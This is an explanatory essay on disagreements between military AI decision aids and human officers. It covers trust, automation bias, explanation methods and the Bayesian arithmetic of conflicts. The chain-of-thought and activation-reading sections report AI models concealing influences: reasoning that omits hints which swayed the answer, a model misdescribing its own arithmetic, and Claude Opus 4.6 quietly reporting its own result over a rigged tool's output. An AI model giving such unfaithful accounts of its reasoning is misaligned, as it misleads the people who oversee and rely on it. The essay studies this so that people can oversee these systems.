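# Trust and the black box problem when military AI conflicts with human judgement

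## When a military AI and the person it advises disagree

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, identify aircraft and propose plans. Often the software gives advice and a person decides, and sometimes that person thinks the advice is wrong. Many of these systems are black boxes, which means the user cannot trace how an input led to an output because the system is too complex, its workings are secret or information about its sources is missing. Trying to check how the system produced its advice therefore often does not resolve the disagreement.

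In a hypothetical case, a system searches drone video and radio intercepts from around a town and marks one building as an enemy command post, with a score of 87%. The officer who must approve or refuse a strike has studied such images for fifteen years and thinks the building is a civilian site, probably a clinic. The staff cannot say what in the data produced the score. The officer also struggles to explain their own view, and can only point to how people come and go at the door. There may be only ten minutes to decide before the vehicles outside leave.

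The officer's view is an intuition, a judgement that comes from recognising a pattern, without steps of reasoning that the officer can report. So neither the officer's view nor the system's recommendation can be fully explained. A conflict arises whenever a system's recommendation differs from the judgement that the person has formed or would form unaided. An officer who sees the system's label before the picture may never form an independent view, so the conflict can go unnoticed.

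### What the system shows, and to whom

The software in the example is a decision-support system, which gives a person a recommendation, ranking or label and leaves the decision to them. Such tools are older than modern AI. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's 2024 report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes one that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It applies a fixed formula, so the same input always gives the same output. Newer systems derive their own rules from training examples, which lets them take on vaguer questions, such as whether a person is likely to be an enemy fighter.

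Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, whereas a decision-support system informs a person's decision. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare the effects of a false identification in each. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it. A decision-support system that makes the same mistake does harm only if a person both believes the output and acts on it, so safety depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output. Some systems can work either way. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target independently.

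Military AI can give its user several kinds of output. The simplest is a label, often with a score beside it. The US military's Maven Smart System, already in use like Israel's Gospel and Lavender, marks a possible target in live video with a yellow box, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Other outputs are ranked lists, such as one of aircraft that could carry out a strike, and complete courses of action. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can add a written argument for the plan.

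The longer outputs combine several judgements. An example in the ICRC report identifies a vehicle as an enemy battle tank and a threat, with 85% confidence, and recommends long-range artillery. A user might agree that the vehicle is a tank but doubt that it threatens anyone, and prefer a different weapon. If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", the user has to accept or reject all three judgements together.

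The users work at every level of command and have anywhere from seconds to months to decide. A gunner in an air defence crew may see an approaching aircraft labelled "hostile" and have to act at once, while a planning staff may work for weeks on a list of proposed targets. A head of government might receive a forecast that a neighbour is preparing for war. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) includes early warning of this sort among the uses it collects from government and industry proposals. These users differ in how far they can check what they are told. The officer in the invented case can at least look at the building, whereas a head of government has no picture that would show whether a forecast of war is right.

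### Four ways a conflict can end

When the system and the person disagree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a building is a command post, exactly one of them is right. The person can either follow the system's advice or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The officer follows it** | Right advice followed: the strike hits a command post | Wrong advice followed: the strike hits a clinic |
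| **The officer rejects it** | Right advice rejected: the command post goes on working | Wrong advice rejected: the clinic is left alone |

Real cases may not fit the table neatly. A building may house both a clinic and a headquarters, and in a dispute over a plan of attack, the machine's plan and the commander's may both be bad. Most of the vocabulary in this field is still based on the table.

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong output, or missing something because the machine gave no alert. The first form is in the top right cell of the table, but the second does not appear because a system that gives no alert offers no advice to follow or reject. If the software had never marked the command post, for example, the officer might not have looked at the building at all. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) adds that people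 with this bias rely on the machine even when evidence contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that the bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

Algorithm aversion, in the bottom left cell, means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is at least as good as the alternative. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, uses an older pair of terms for similar ideas. "Misuse" means relying on automation inappropriately, and "disuse" means rejecting its capabilities. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators refused to use automated controllers.

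Both terms describe tendencies, so a single bad outcome doesn't prove either one. A good system is sometimes wrong, and an officer who sensibly follows it will then be wrong too. Deferring to the system can also be the correct policy. Kahn notes that F/A-18 pilots have instructions to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a US aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle of climb more safely than they would.

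To measure how a person tends to respond when an AI disagrees with them, researchers need many conflicts and the right answer to each. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines two rates. Relative AI-reliance is how often the person switched to the system's answer when the system was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their own answer when the system was wrong. Someone who always judged the advice correctly would score 100% on both.

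How often a commander follows a system's advice does not show how well the commander judges when to follow it. Suppose two commanders each face 100 conflicts with a system that is right in 60 of them, and both follow it 55 times. The first follows it in 50 of the 60 cases where it is right and 5 of the 40 where it is wrong, and so makes 85 correct decisions. The second follows it in 33 of the 60 and 22 of the 40, or 55% of each, and makes 51 correct decisions, fewer than the 60 that always following the system would have produced. The second commander defers both too much and too little, following the system 22 times when it is wrong and overruling it 27 times when it is right.

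Counting how often people agree with the system is an even cruder measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a person whose own judgement already matched the system's output has not necessarily relied on it. Experimenters can get round this by having people answer before and after seeing the advice. A headquarters often has no record of what the officer would have decided alone, so a high approval rate may reflect deference or only that the targets were obvious to everyone.

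### Trust, reliance and confidence

Trust is a belief that the system will perform as expected, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is acting on the system's recommendations, which an observer can record regardless of what the person says about trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly describes trust as involving a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance as concerning whether people act on that party's advice. Public discussion tends to treat both as a question of whether soldiers "trust" AI.

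An officer who writes "I do not trust this system" on a survey form and approves all forty of its targets the next day has low trust and high reliance. Orders, workload or the lack of any other source of information could explain the difference. Trust can also be high and reliance low, as with the operators Lee and See mention who trust an automatic system and mean to use it but do not have time to engage it. In their account, trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, and it does so especially when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely. Raees and Papangelis (2026) go further in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments. They conclude that researchers cannot tell from measures of trust whether people rely on AI appropriately, which means distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference.

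Armies should therefore aim for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is for the task at hand, rather than simply for more trust. An officer who accepts the system's tank detections in open desert but checks every one in a town, because tests showed that it errs there, has calibrated trust. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's reliability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also distinguish trust in particular functions of a system from trust in the whole. The officer might have good reason to believe the same software about vehicles but doubt it about buildings.

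Calibrated confidence sounds similar but is a property of the machine. A system has it if about 80% of the cases it rates 80% certain turn out right. For the invented system, roughly 87 of every 100 buildings scored at 87% would be correctly identified. Neither kind of calibration guarantees the other. A user may ignore perfectly calibrated scores, and a user who knows that a system's scores run high can mark them down and decide well.

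The wording on the screen affects how people interpret such numbers. Probasco and colleagues compare a message that gives a 90% chance of an uprising with one stating that, in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, unrest followed within a given number of weeks. The second message shows readers what was counted and lets them consider that this case may differ from the earlier ones, while a bare "87%" next to a building does neither.

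### What war adds

Doctors and pilots also disagree with their machines, and much of the research on advice comes from civilian life. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used novices, and the common settings were education, business and leisure. Several features of war make an officer's position harder than a doctor's or pilot's.

There is little time to resolve such a disagreement, and AI can leave even less. Commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now receive them within minutes, with targets already marked, the Pentagon's AI chief said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Waiting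 also carries risks. Probasco and colleagues cite a rule of thumb, made famous by the American general Colin Powell, that a commander should have at least 40% of the relevant information before deciding, but that waiting for more than 70% will probably make the decision too late. But the ICRC notes that armies have recognised "tactical patience", a deliberate slowing of the tempo, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. In the invented case, ten minutes might be enough for one more drone pass, but hardly enough to investigate the score.

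An enemy also tries to deceive both the system and the officer. Opposing forces hide their most valuable equipment, which is often rare anyway, so a system may have few examples to learn from. They also change their behaviour, which the ICRC warns can quickly make training data obsolete. An enemy who learns that radio masts attract attention can put one on a clinic or take one off a headquarters. The officer's experience can become outdated too, since fifteen years of looking at pictures may have taught the officer the habits of a different opponent. A decoy might fool only the software or only the officer, and no one can tell which from the disagreement alone.

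It is also hard to find out who was right. A weather forecaster learns the answer the next day, thousands of times over, but an officer deciding on a strike may never learn it. If the officer refuses the strike, perhaps nobody from that side will ever enter the building, and if the officer approves it, analysts may have only aerial views of the rubble to examine. Blanchard and Bruun observe that faults in AI systems sometimes become noticeable only after they have caused significant harm. Formal testing has gaps as well. Probasco and colleagues, citing an earlier review, report that few tactical or operational models other than physics-based ones have ever been adequately validated. With so few known answers, it is hard to judge how reliable either the machine or the officer is in cases like this one.

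Finally, both acting and failing to act can cause irreversible harm. A strike on a clinic kills people, but a command post left standing may direct fire that kills the officer's own soldiers, and an air defence crew that dismisses a correct warning may lose its ship. Refusing when in doubt is a defensible rule for a strike on a building, but it is dangerous when the AI warns of an incoming missile.

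Writers on military AI have mostly worried that people will defer to it too much. Kahn, for example, ranks unmitigated automation bias first among the dangers of human-machine teams. Deferring too little would need a different remedy. If officers approve the system's advice too readily, an army could require a second source for every target, or hide the score until the officer has written down a judgement. If they refuse advice that is better than their own judgement, more chances to refuse would make matters worse, and the army would do better to let them practise with the system on cases whose answers are known. To choose between these remedies, the army needs evidence on whether officers in this role defer to the machine too much or too little, or, like the second commander, do both.

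## Why the reasons behind a recommendation are hard to recover

In the hypothetical case, the staff could not say what in the data had produced the score of 87%. Four barriers could be responsible. The system may have learned a calculation that has no human-readable steps, or it may have merged its sources so thoroughly that nobody can tell which report the score is based on. A government or company may be keeping the system's workings secret. The recommendation may also follow a strategy that suits the system's objective but looks wrong to anyone trained in military doctrine. Several of these barriers can affect the same recommendation, and removing one often does not remove the others.

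### Where the reasons get lost

A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern image recognition and all large language models, learns its rules from examples instead of having engineers write them. Engineers choose a structure with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure changes the weights until the outputs fit the examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how such models work internally, says that people specify how the models learn but not what they learn. An image of the building enters as a grid of numbers, which the network multiplies and adds in layer after layer until it outputs 0.87. An engineer can print every multiplication, but no single line of the printout means "there is a radio mast on the roof", because the network usually spreads a concept over many numbers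 and uses each number for many concepts.

Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that are opaque to their developers from those that are opaque to subject experts or ordinary users. A description of the network's layers might satisfy an engineer but be useless to a military officer.

Even when the calculation is simple, the reasons behind a recommendation can be lost because the software did not record where its evidence came from. Suppose that one in four buildings of a certain type is a command post, which is odds of 1 to 3. A radio intercept from one of these buildings is four times as likely if it is a command post as if it is not, and an informant's report is five times as likely. If the two are independent, the odds become 1/3 × 4 × 5, or 20 to 3, a probability of 87%. But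 if the informant was only repeating talk about the intercepted radio traffic, the report adds nothing, and the odds are 4 to 3, or 57%. Software that treats the two as independent shows the officer 87% in both cases. Without a record of the report's origin, the officer cannot tell from the software which case applies, and studying the weights cannot recover that information. The software has to store the origin of each report when the report comes in.

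When a system is secret, someone knows how it works but cannot or will not share it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example from the California wildfires of 2018, when Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. Probasco and colleagues did not know exactly how the military products they reviewed worked, and they warn that commanders may be in the same position. Classification may also prevent the officer from seeing the intercept. Secrecy can be justified, since an enemy could use the same details to deceive the system. An army can give a cleared inspector access, but the system may turn out to be a neural network that no one can interpret.

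Finally, a recommendation can be hard to understand because it is good in an unfamiliar way. A standard example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) recounts that Go masters first dismissed the move as a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal. Hill and Blair expect military AI to produce plans like this, and argue that the more original a plan is, the less commanders will understand it at first. They compare such plans to General Grant's in 1863 to cut loose from his supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear, which his subordinate Sherman thought reckless but which worked. Even a truthful explanation might not help in such a case. If a system chose a plan because it won most of the simulated battles, telling the officer so would give him or her nothing to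 check against experience.

Go is a poor model of war. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change and the final count settles who won, so a program can play itself repeatedly and learn from results that are certainly correct. A planning system has to practise in a simulator, and few combat models have been adequately validated. Its plan may do well only because the simulator is wrong about something, such as how fast trucks move through mud. Probasco and colleagues add that more data cannot remove all uncertainty about an opponent, and compare the problem to predicting a move in rock, paper, scissors. AlphaGo's Move 37 is also famous because it succeeded. In the fourth game of the same match, AlphaGo lost after a run of odd-looking moves that were simply bad. Someone looking at a strange plan before the battle cannot tell whether it is good or bad.

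### Dividing a score among the features

Many explanation tools leave the trained system as it is and try to account for its outputs afterwards. One family, feature attribution, gives each feature of the input a share of the score. A common version uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a group fairly among its members. For feature *i* out of *n* features, it is

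φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of features that does not include *i*, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the system's score when only those features are present. The sum runs over every such set. The formula gives the average change in the score when feature *i* is added, across every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

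Suppose the invented system uses three features: a mast on the roof, vehicles outside and radio traffic. It scores each combination as follows.

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Mast | 32 |
| Vehicles | 26 |
| Radio traffic | 38 |
| Mast and vehicles | 38 |
| Mast and radio traffic | 72 |
| Vehicles and radio traffic | 44 |
| All three | 87 |

Three features can be added in six orders. The mast comes first in two of them and adds 12 points each time. When it comes second, it adds 12 points after the vehicles and 34 after the radio traffic. In the other two orders it comes last and adds 43. Its Shapley value is the average of these six contributions, (12 + 12 + 12 + 34 + 43 + 43) / 6 = 26. The same calculation gives 9 for the vehicles and 32 for the radio traffic, and these three values plus the starting score of 20 add up to 87.

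The officer now knows that the vehicles hardly mattered, which is useful if people have been arguing about them. But the shares don't show how the features work together. The mast and the radio traffic add 12 and 18 points separately but 52 as a pair, so the system is reacting to the combination. The shares also don't show whether that reaction is right, since a clinic may also have a mast and a radio.

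This method is harder to apply to real images. Scoring every combination of three features takes only 8 scores, but 20 features take more than a million, so software has to estimate each feature's share from a sample of combinations. It also needs a way to remove the mast from the image. It might cover the mast with bare roof or a grey patch, but if the network never saw grey patches in training, the patch itself may affect the score.

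Afroogh and colleagues object more generally to explaining a black box with a second, simpler model. They argue that if the second model matched the first completely, the first would no longer be a black box. So the second model must be unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful it is. That seems too strong as an argument against partial explanations. The shares in the example are exact for the eight scores in the table, though it is uncertain whether those scores reflect how the system treats real buildings.

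### Finding the smallest change that flips the label

A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have to change for the system to give a different answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 at high risk of heart disease. The explanation might be that the model would have predicted low risk if his blood pressure had been 110. A counterfactual is valid if the changed input flips the output, and minimal if no smaller change would. For an input z and a system f, the minimal counterfactual is the z′ that minimises the distance d(z, z′) while f(z′) gives the other label.

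If the invented system labels a building a command post at 70 points or more, the table shows which single removals would change the label. Without the vehicles, the score is 72 and the label stays. Without the mast it is 44, and without the radio traffic it is 38, so removing either one flips the label. The officer can act on that, because ten minutes may be enough to find out whether the mast is really a flagpole. Since each flip takes only one removal, which one counts as the smaller change depends on how the designers measure distance.

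Software can search for counterfactuals by changing the input and running the system again. The seven language models that Mayne and colleagues tested were bad at producing counterfactuals when asked directly. The tests used simple prediction tasks about income, house prices and heart disease. The researchers first collected each model's prediction for every possible combination of features, so they knew which changes would flip it. When asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that flipped the prediction but changed the input far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3, asked what would make it predict a price above $1.5 million, chose the largest possible house in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change, the models often changed too little to flip the prediction. On the income task, the share of valid answers fell from 97% to 36% on average. Newer models may do better than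 these 2025 ones, but running the changed case is a safer test than asking the model about it.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated such tests for language models in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). Google's Gemma 3 model misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut the errors to 1 in 30, so the original names had caused most of them. A complete investigation takes 5 to 15 experiments and costs about $1 to $2.

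Similar tests can show how fragile a recommendation is without finding its cause. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) repeat the same question, reorder or reword the options, make the situation more specific, and then move to broader or related situations. A recommendation that fails either of the first two checks gets the lowest grade. If a planning model recommends whichever of two routes is listed first, its stated reasons for choosing that route deserve little weight. For all seven models tested, higher-graded recommendations also tended to be ones that independent people agreed on, though people can agree on a bad choice.

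### Written reasoning from language models

Large language models can produce text that looks much more like an officer's reasons. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. A model can therefore improve its answer by first writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and building on them. But developers often train such models by rewarding correct final answers, and a model can earn that reward even if its chain of thought doesn't describe how it reached the answer.

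A lot of computation also happens inside the network between one token and the next. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small Claude model adding 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal activity found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers "near 36" and "near 60". When they asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. That account was plausible and would have produced the right sum, but it left out part of what the model did.

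Barez and colleagues count written reasoning as faithful only if its steps affect the answer, the answer depends on those steps, and the steps include every important cause. They also ask for sound logic, but concede that a faithful record of bad reasoning would contain bad logic.

Researchers usually test a model's written reasoning by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then with six different hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that option, and another was a claim that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as having influenced a model if the model switched to the hinted answer. This happened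 10,276 times, and the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

The models' reasoning acknowledged hints about stolen answer keys 79.4% of the time, but the professor's opinion only 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. The lower rates are more worrying for a headquarters. A staff officer who writes in the prompt that the general favours the northern route has given the model a hint much like the professor's opinion, and may get back a well-argued plan for that route with no mention of the general.

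These percentages depend heavily on the method. An earlier study found acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgment. Classifying the responses in Young's data a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

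Reasoning models produce a long working text and then a shorter final answer, and many products mainly show the answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of cases where a hint influenced the answer, the hint appeared only in the working text, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither. An army that buys such a system should ask for the full working text, even though it will sometimes leave out what influenced the answer.

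Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests make written reasoning look worse than it is. Any short account of a huge calculation must leave things out, they argue, and leaving out the hint does not make the rest false. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so in those cases the reasoning had affected the answer. They also sampled repeatedly to see whether the reasoning would eventually mention the hint. With the professor hint, one small Gemma model mentioned it at least once in 16 tries about 90% of the time. Two other models stayed below 50%, and for hints hidden in formatting or data tags, more tries made little difference.

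Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not prove that the whole text is made up. But the missing item may be the one that matters to the officer. If the score depended on a mislabelled map, the officer will not learn that from three accurate paragraphs about vehicle movements.

### Reading the model's internals

Researchers can also bypass the written reasoning and examine activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a way to turn these into ordinary text. One language model describes a set of activations in writing, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which pushes the descriptions to carry more information.

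Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method of tracing causes inside the network supported this. A comparable military system would report its own expectation when it was supposed to report a sensor reading. The user would want to know this even if the expectation was correct.

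The descriptions also contain false statements. One description of a text about Korean historical records included the name of a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for recurring themes and checking them by other means. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the standard training makes descriptions more useful for predicting what a model will do, but also adds unsupported details.

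Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, think the problem lies in the training goal, because a description can contain enough information to identify a set of activations and still be wrong about what they do. However, there is some evidence that at least some descriptions capture things that affect the output. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, converted it back to activations and put the difference into the model, the model's rhyme changed about half the time.

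An officer who disputes a recommendation wants to know what caused it, and tools for reading a model's activations have so far been poor at showing this. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the method's descriptions of activations reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. The paper's improvements to the method helped on most of its other tests but not on this one. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, did not make its predictions any better than they were with the transcript alone. The descriptions often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them in only 0.6% of the cases where the change had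 an effect. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models with deliberately implanted hidden behaviours, so they may be better at exposing such behaviours than at explaining a single decision. They also need access to the model's internals, which a vendor may refuse.

### Building models that people can follow

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build models whose reasoning people can follow from the start, instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* questions whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box.

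A concept bottleneck model first converts the input into concepts that people recognise, then calculates the output from those concepts, often as a weighted sum. For the building, it might report a mast, armed guards and no ambulances, along with the weight of each. If the mast is actually a flagpole, the officer can set that concept to zero and see the new score immediately. The explanation is faithful at least for the step from concepts to output, because that step uses only the listed concepts.

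Recent work weakens the long-standing claim that interpretable models must perform much worse. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, around a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Its average benchmark score came within about 10% of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They also found that the overhead of the concept layer stayed small and roughly constant as models grew. However, these results come from the model's own developer, Guide Labs, and some information still reaches the output through a channel with no human labels.

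The harder objection is that suitable interpretable models may not exist for the tasks armies care about. Steerling-8B works with text and code. Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could replace black boxes, but a bottleneck model for drone video would still need a neural network to identify a "mast" from pixels, and that step would be as opaque as before. The officer would still be better off, with a claim to check against the picture. With fused intelligence, the concepts might be clear, but the system would still count the same informant twice unless it also tracked its sources.

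Planning is probably the hardest case. A plan's value depends largely on how it holds up against the enemy's possible responses, which may number in the thousands. A planner restricted to concepts from existing doctrine would be easier to follow, but might never find the equivalent of AlphaGo's Move 37. For narrower tasks, an army can test whether an interpretable model is less accurate than a black box by building both and comparing their errors on the same cases. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, most people who use machine learning do not try to build the interpretable model.

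## How likely the machine is to be right when an officer disagrees

When nobody can find out the reasons behind a recommendation, the officer can still ask how often the system has been right before. Suppose tests show that the system identifies buildings correctly 90% of the time, while the officer is right 80% of the time. When the two disagree, the system has about a 69% chance of being right, not 90%, because disagreement from a fairly reliable person is evidence that the system has made a mistake.

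### The basic calculation

This example assumes that every building is either a command post or a clinic, that the two are equally common, and that the system is right 90% of the time and the officer 80% on both kinds. It also assumes that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. In 100 cases, both will be right about 72 times (0.9 × 0.8) and both wrong about twice (0.1 × 0.2). The system alone will be right about 18 times and the officer alone about 8. They therefore disagree in about 26 cases, and the system is right in 18 of them, or 69%.

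For a system with accuracy *a* and an officer with accuracy *h*, the formula is

P(system right | conflict) = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

Agreement between them is much stronger evidence. They agree in 74 cases and are right in 72, or 97%.

The officer's accuracy also changes from hour to hour. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up, and warns that small lapses may go unnoticed. If fatigue lowers the officer's accuracy to 65%, the system is right in 83% of conflicts.

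### When hostile objects are rare

Command posts and clinics are unlikely to be equally common, and most aircraft near a warship are not attacking it. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 objects are hostile and the accuracies stay the same.

| System's label | Officer's judgement | Hostile objects | Harmless objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Hostile | 72 | 18 |
| Hostile | Harmless | 18 | 72 |
| Harmless | Hostile | 8 | 162 |
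| Harmless | Harmless | 2 | 648 |

When the system labels an object hostile and the officer disagrees, the object is hostile in only 18 of 90 cases, or 20%. When the system labels an object harmless and the officer disagrees, the object is hostile in 8 of 170 cases, or about 5%. The system is still right in 180 of the 260 conflicts, the same 69% as before, but in 162 of those 180 it has correctly labelled an object harmless. A crew that applied the 69% figure to a "hostile" label would greatly overestimate the chance that the object was hostile.

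### What each mistake costs

The officer also has to consider how bad each mistake would be. If a wrongful strike costs *W* and a missed target costs *M*, striking has the lower expected cost only when the probability *p* that the target is real satisfies

p > W / (W + M)

If a wrongful strike is four times as bad as a missed one, the officer should strike only if the machine is more than 80% likely to be right. At 69%, the officer should refuse. In 100 conflicts like this one, striking every time would cause 31 wrongful strikes, which are as bad as 124 missed ones, while refusing every time would cause 69 missed strikes. So an officer can be right to reject advice that is probably correct. An auditor who counted only how often the system was right could mistake a record of such refusals for algorithm aversion.

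The ratio of four to one is a moral and military judgement, and in other cases failing to fire can be the worse mistake. If missing an attack drone is ten times as bad as wasting an interceptor on a bird, the crew should fire whenever the chance that the object is a drone is above 1/11, or about 9%, so a 20% chance is more than enough.

When there is time, the officer can ask for a second look. Suppose a second analyst, who is right 80% of the time and errs independently, examines a new drone pass over the disputed building. If the analyst agrees with the system, the probability of a command post rises from 69% to 90%, above the 80% needed to justify a strike. If the analyst disagrees, it falls to 36%. In the example with rare targets, the same check could raise the probability only from 20% to 50%, so it could not change the decision alone.

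Two independent opinions that agree can also justify an action that neither would justify alone. In the table, 50% of the objects the system labels hostile are hostile, compared with 31% of those the officer labels hostile. When both label an object hostile, the figure reaches 80%, the break-even point for the strike. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for a rare disease, where neither a doctor nor an AI may be sure enough alone to start treatment.

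### When both rely on the same data

Independent errors are a convenient assumption, but smoke over a town makes the picture harder for the software and the officer alike. A standard measure of how far errors coincide is the correlation φ, which is 0 when they are independent. The probability that both are wrong is then

(1 − a)(1 − h) + φ √[a(1 − a)h(1 − h)]

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.41 between small groups of people and an AI model, on questions about topics such as deceptive AI and bias. With that correlation in the even-odds example, the officer and the system are both wrong in about 7 of 100 cases instead of 2. The officer therefore catches only 3 of the system's 10 errors instead of 8, and the two disagree in 16 cases instead of 26. The system is right in 81% of those disagreements, just above the 80% threshold. So whether the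 officer should accept the strike can depend on a correlation that a headquarters has probably never measured.

Correlated errors also make agreement less reassuring. In the same example, the share of agreements in which both are wrong rises from about 3% to 8%. In an extreme case, an old database lists a school as a barracks, the software reads the entry, and the officer learned about the area from the same file. They agree, so nobody has a reason to investigate. Sgourdou (2026), citing CNN, reported that US personnel ignored warnings about old data in the target database before the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

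A second AI model may be a worse check than a person. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the correlation between two models was 0.60, and at least one of them was right on 75% of the questions, compared with 78 to 79% when a model was paired with people. But people who share training can have the same blind spots. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of two radiologists, each right 75% of the time. If they trained at the same institution and their errors have a correlation of 0.80, choosing whichever answer is more confident probably cannot improve on either radiologist alone.

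How much human and AI errors overlap varies a lot by task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on most of its datasets, when the person and the AI disagreed, the AI was right substantially more often than the person. On one dataset, Hidden Agenda, their errors hardly overlapped and they disagreed in 60% of cases. These are civilian tests, and some datasets contained only 5 to 14 cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong.

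People may also fail to notice the overlap. Amin and colleagues model a person who double-counts information that the AI has also used, such as the informant's report in the earlier example. In their model, a weak AI with a moderate overlap makes the person's decisions worse than they would be without its advice. If the overlap is large, it is always better for either the person or the AI to decide alone. The results are theoretical, but they suggest that an army should ask where a system gets its data before asking how accurate it is.

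### When an officer's intuition deserves weight

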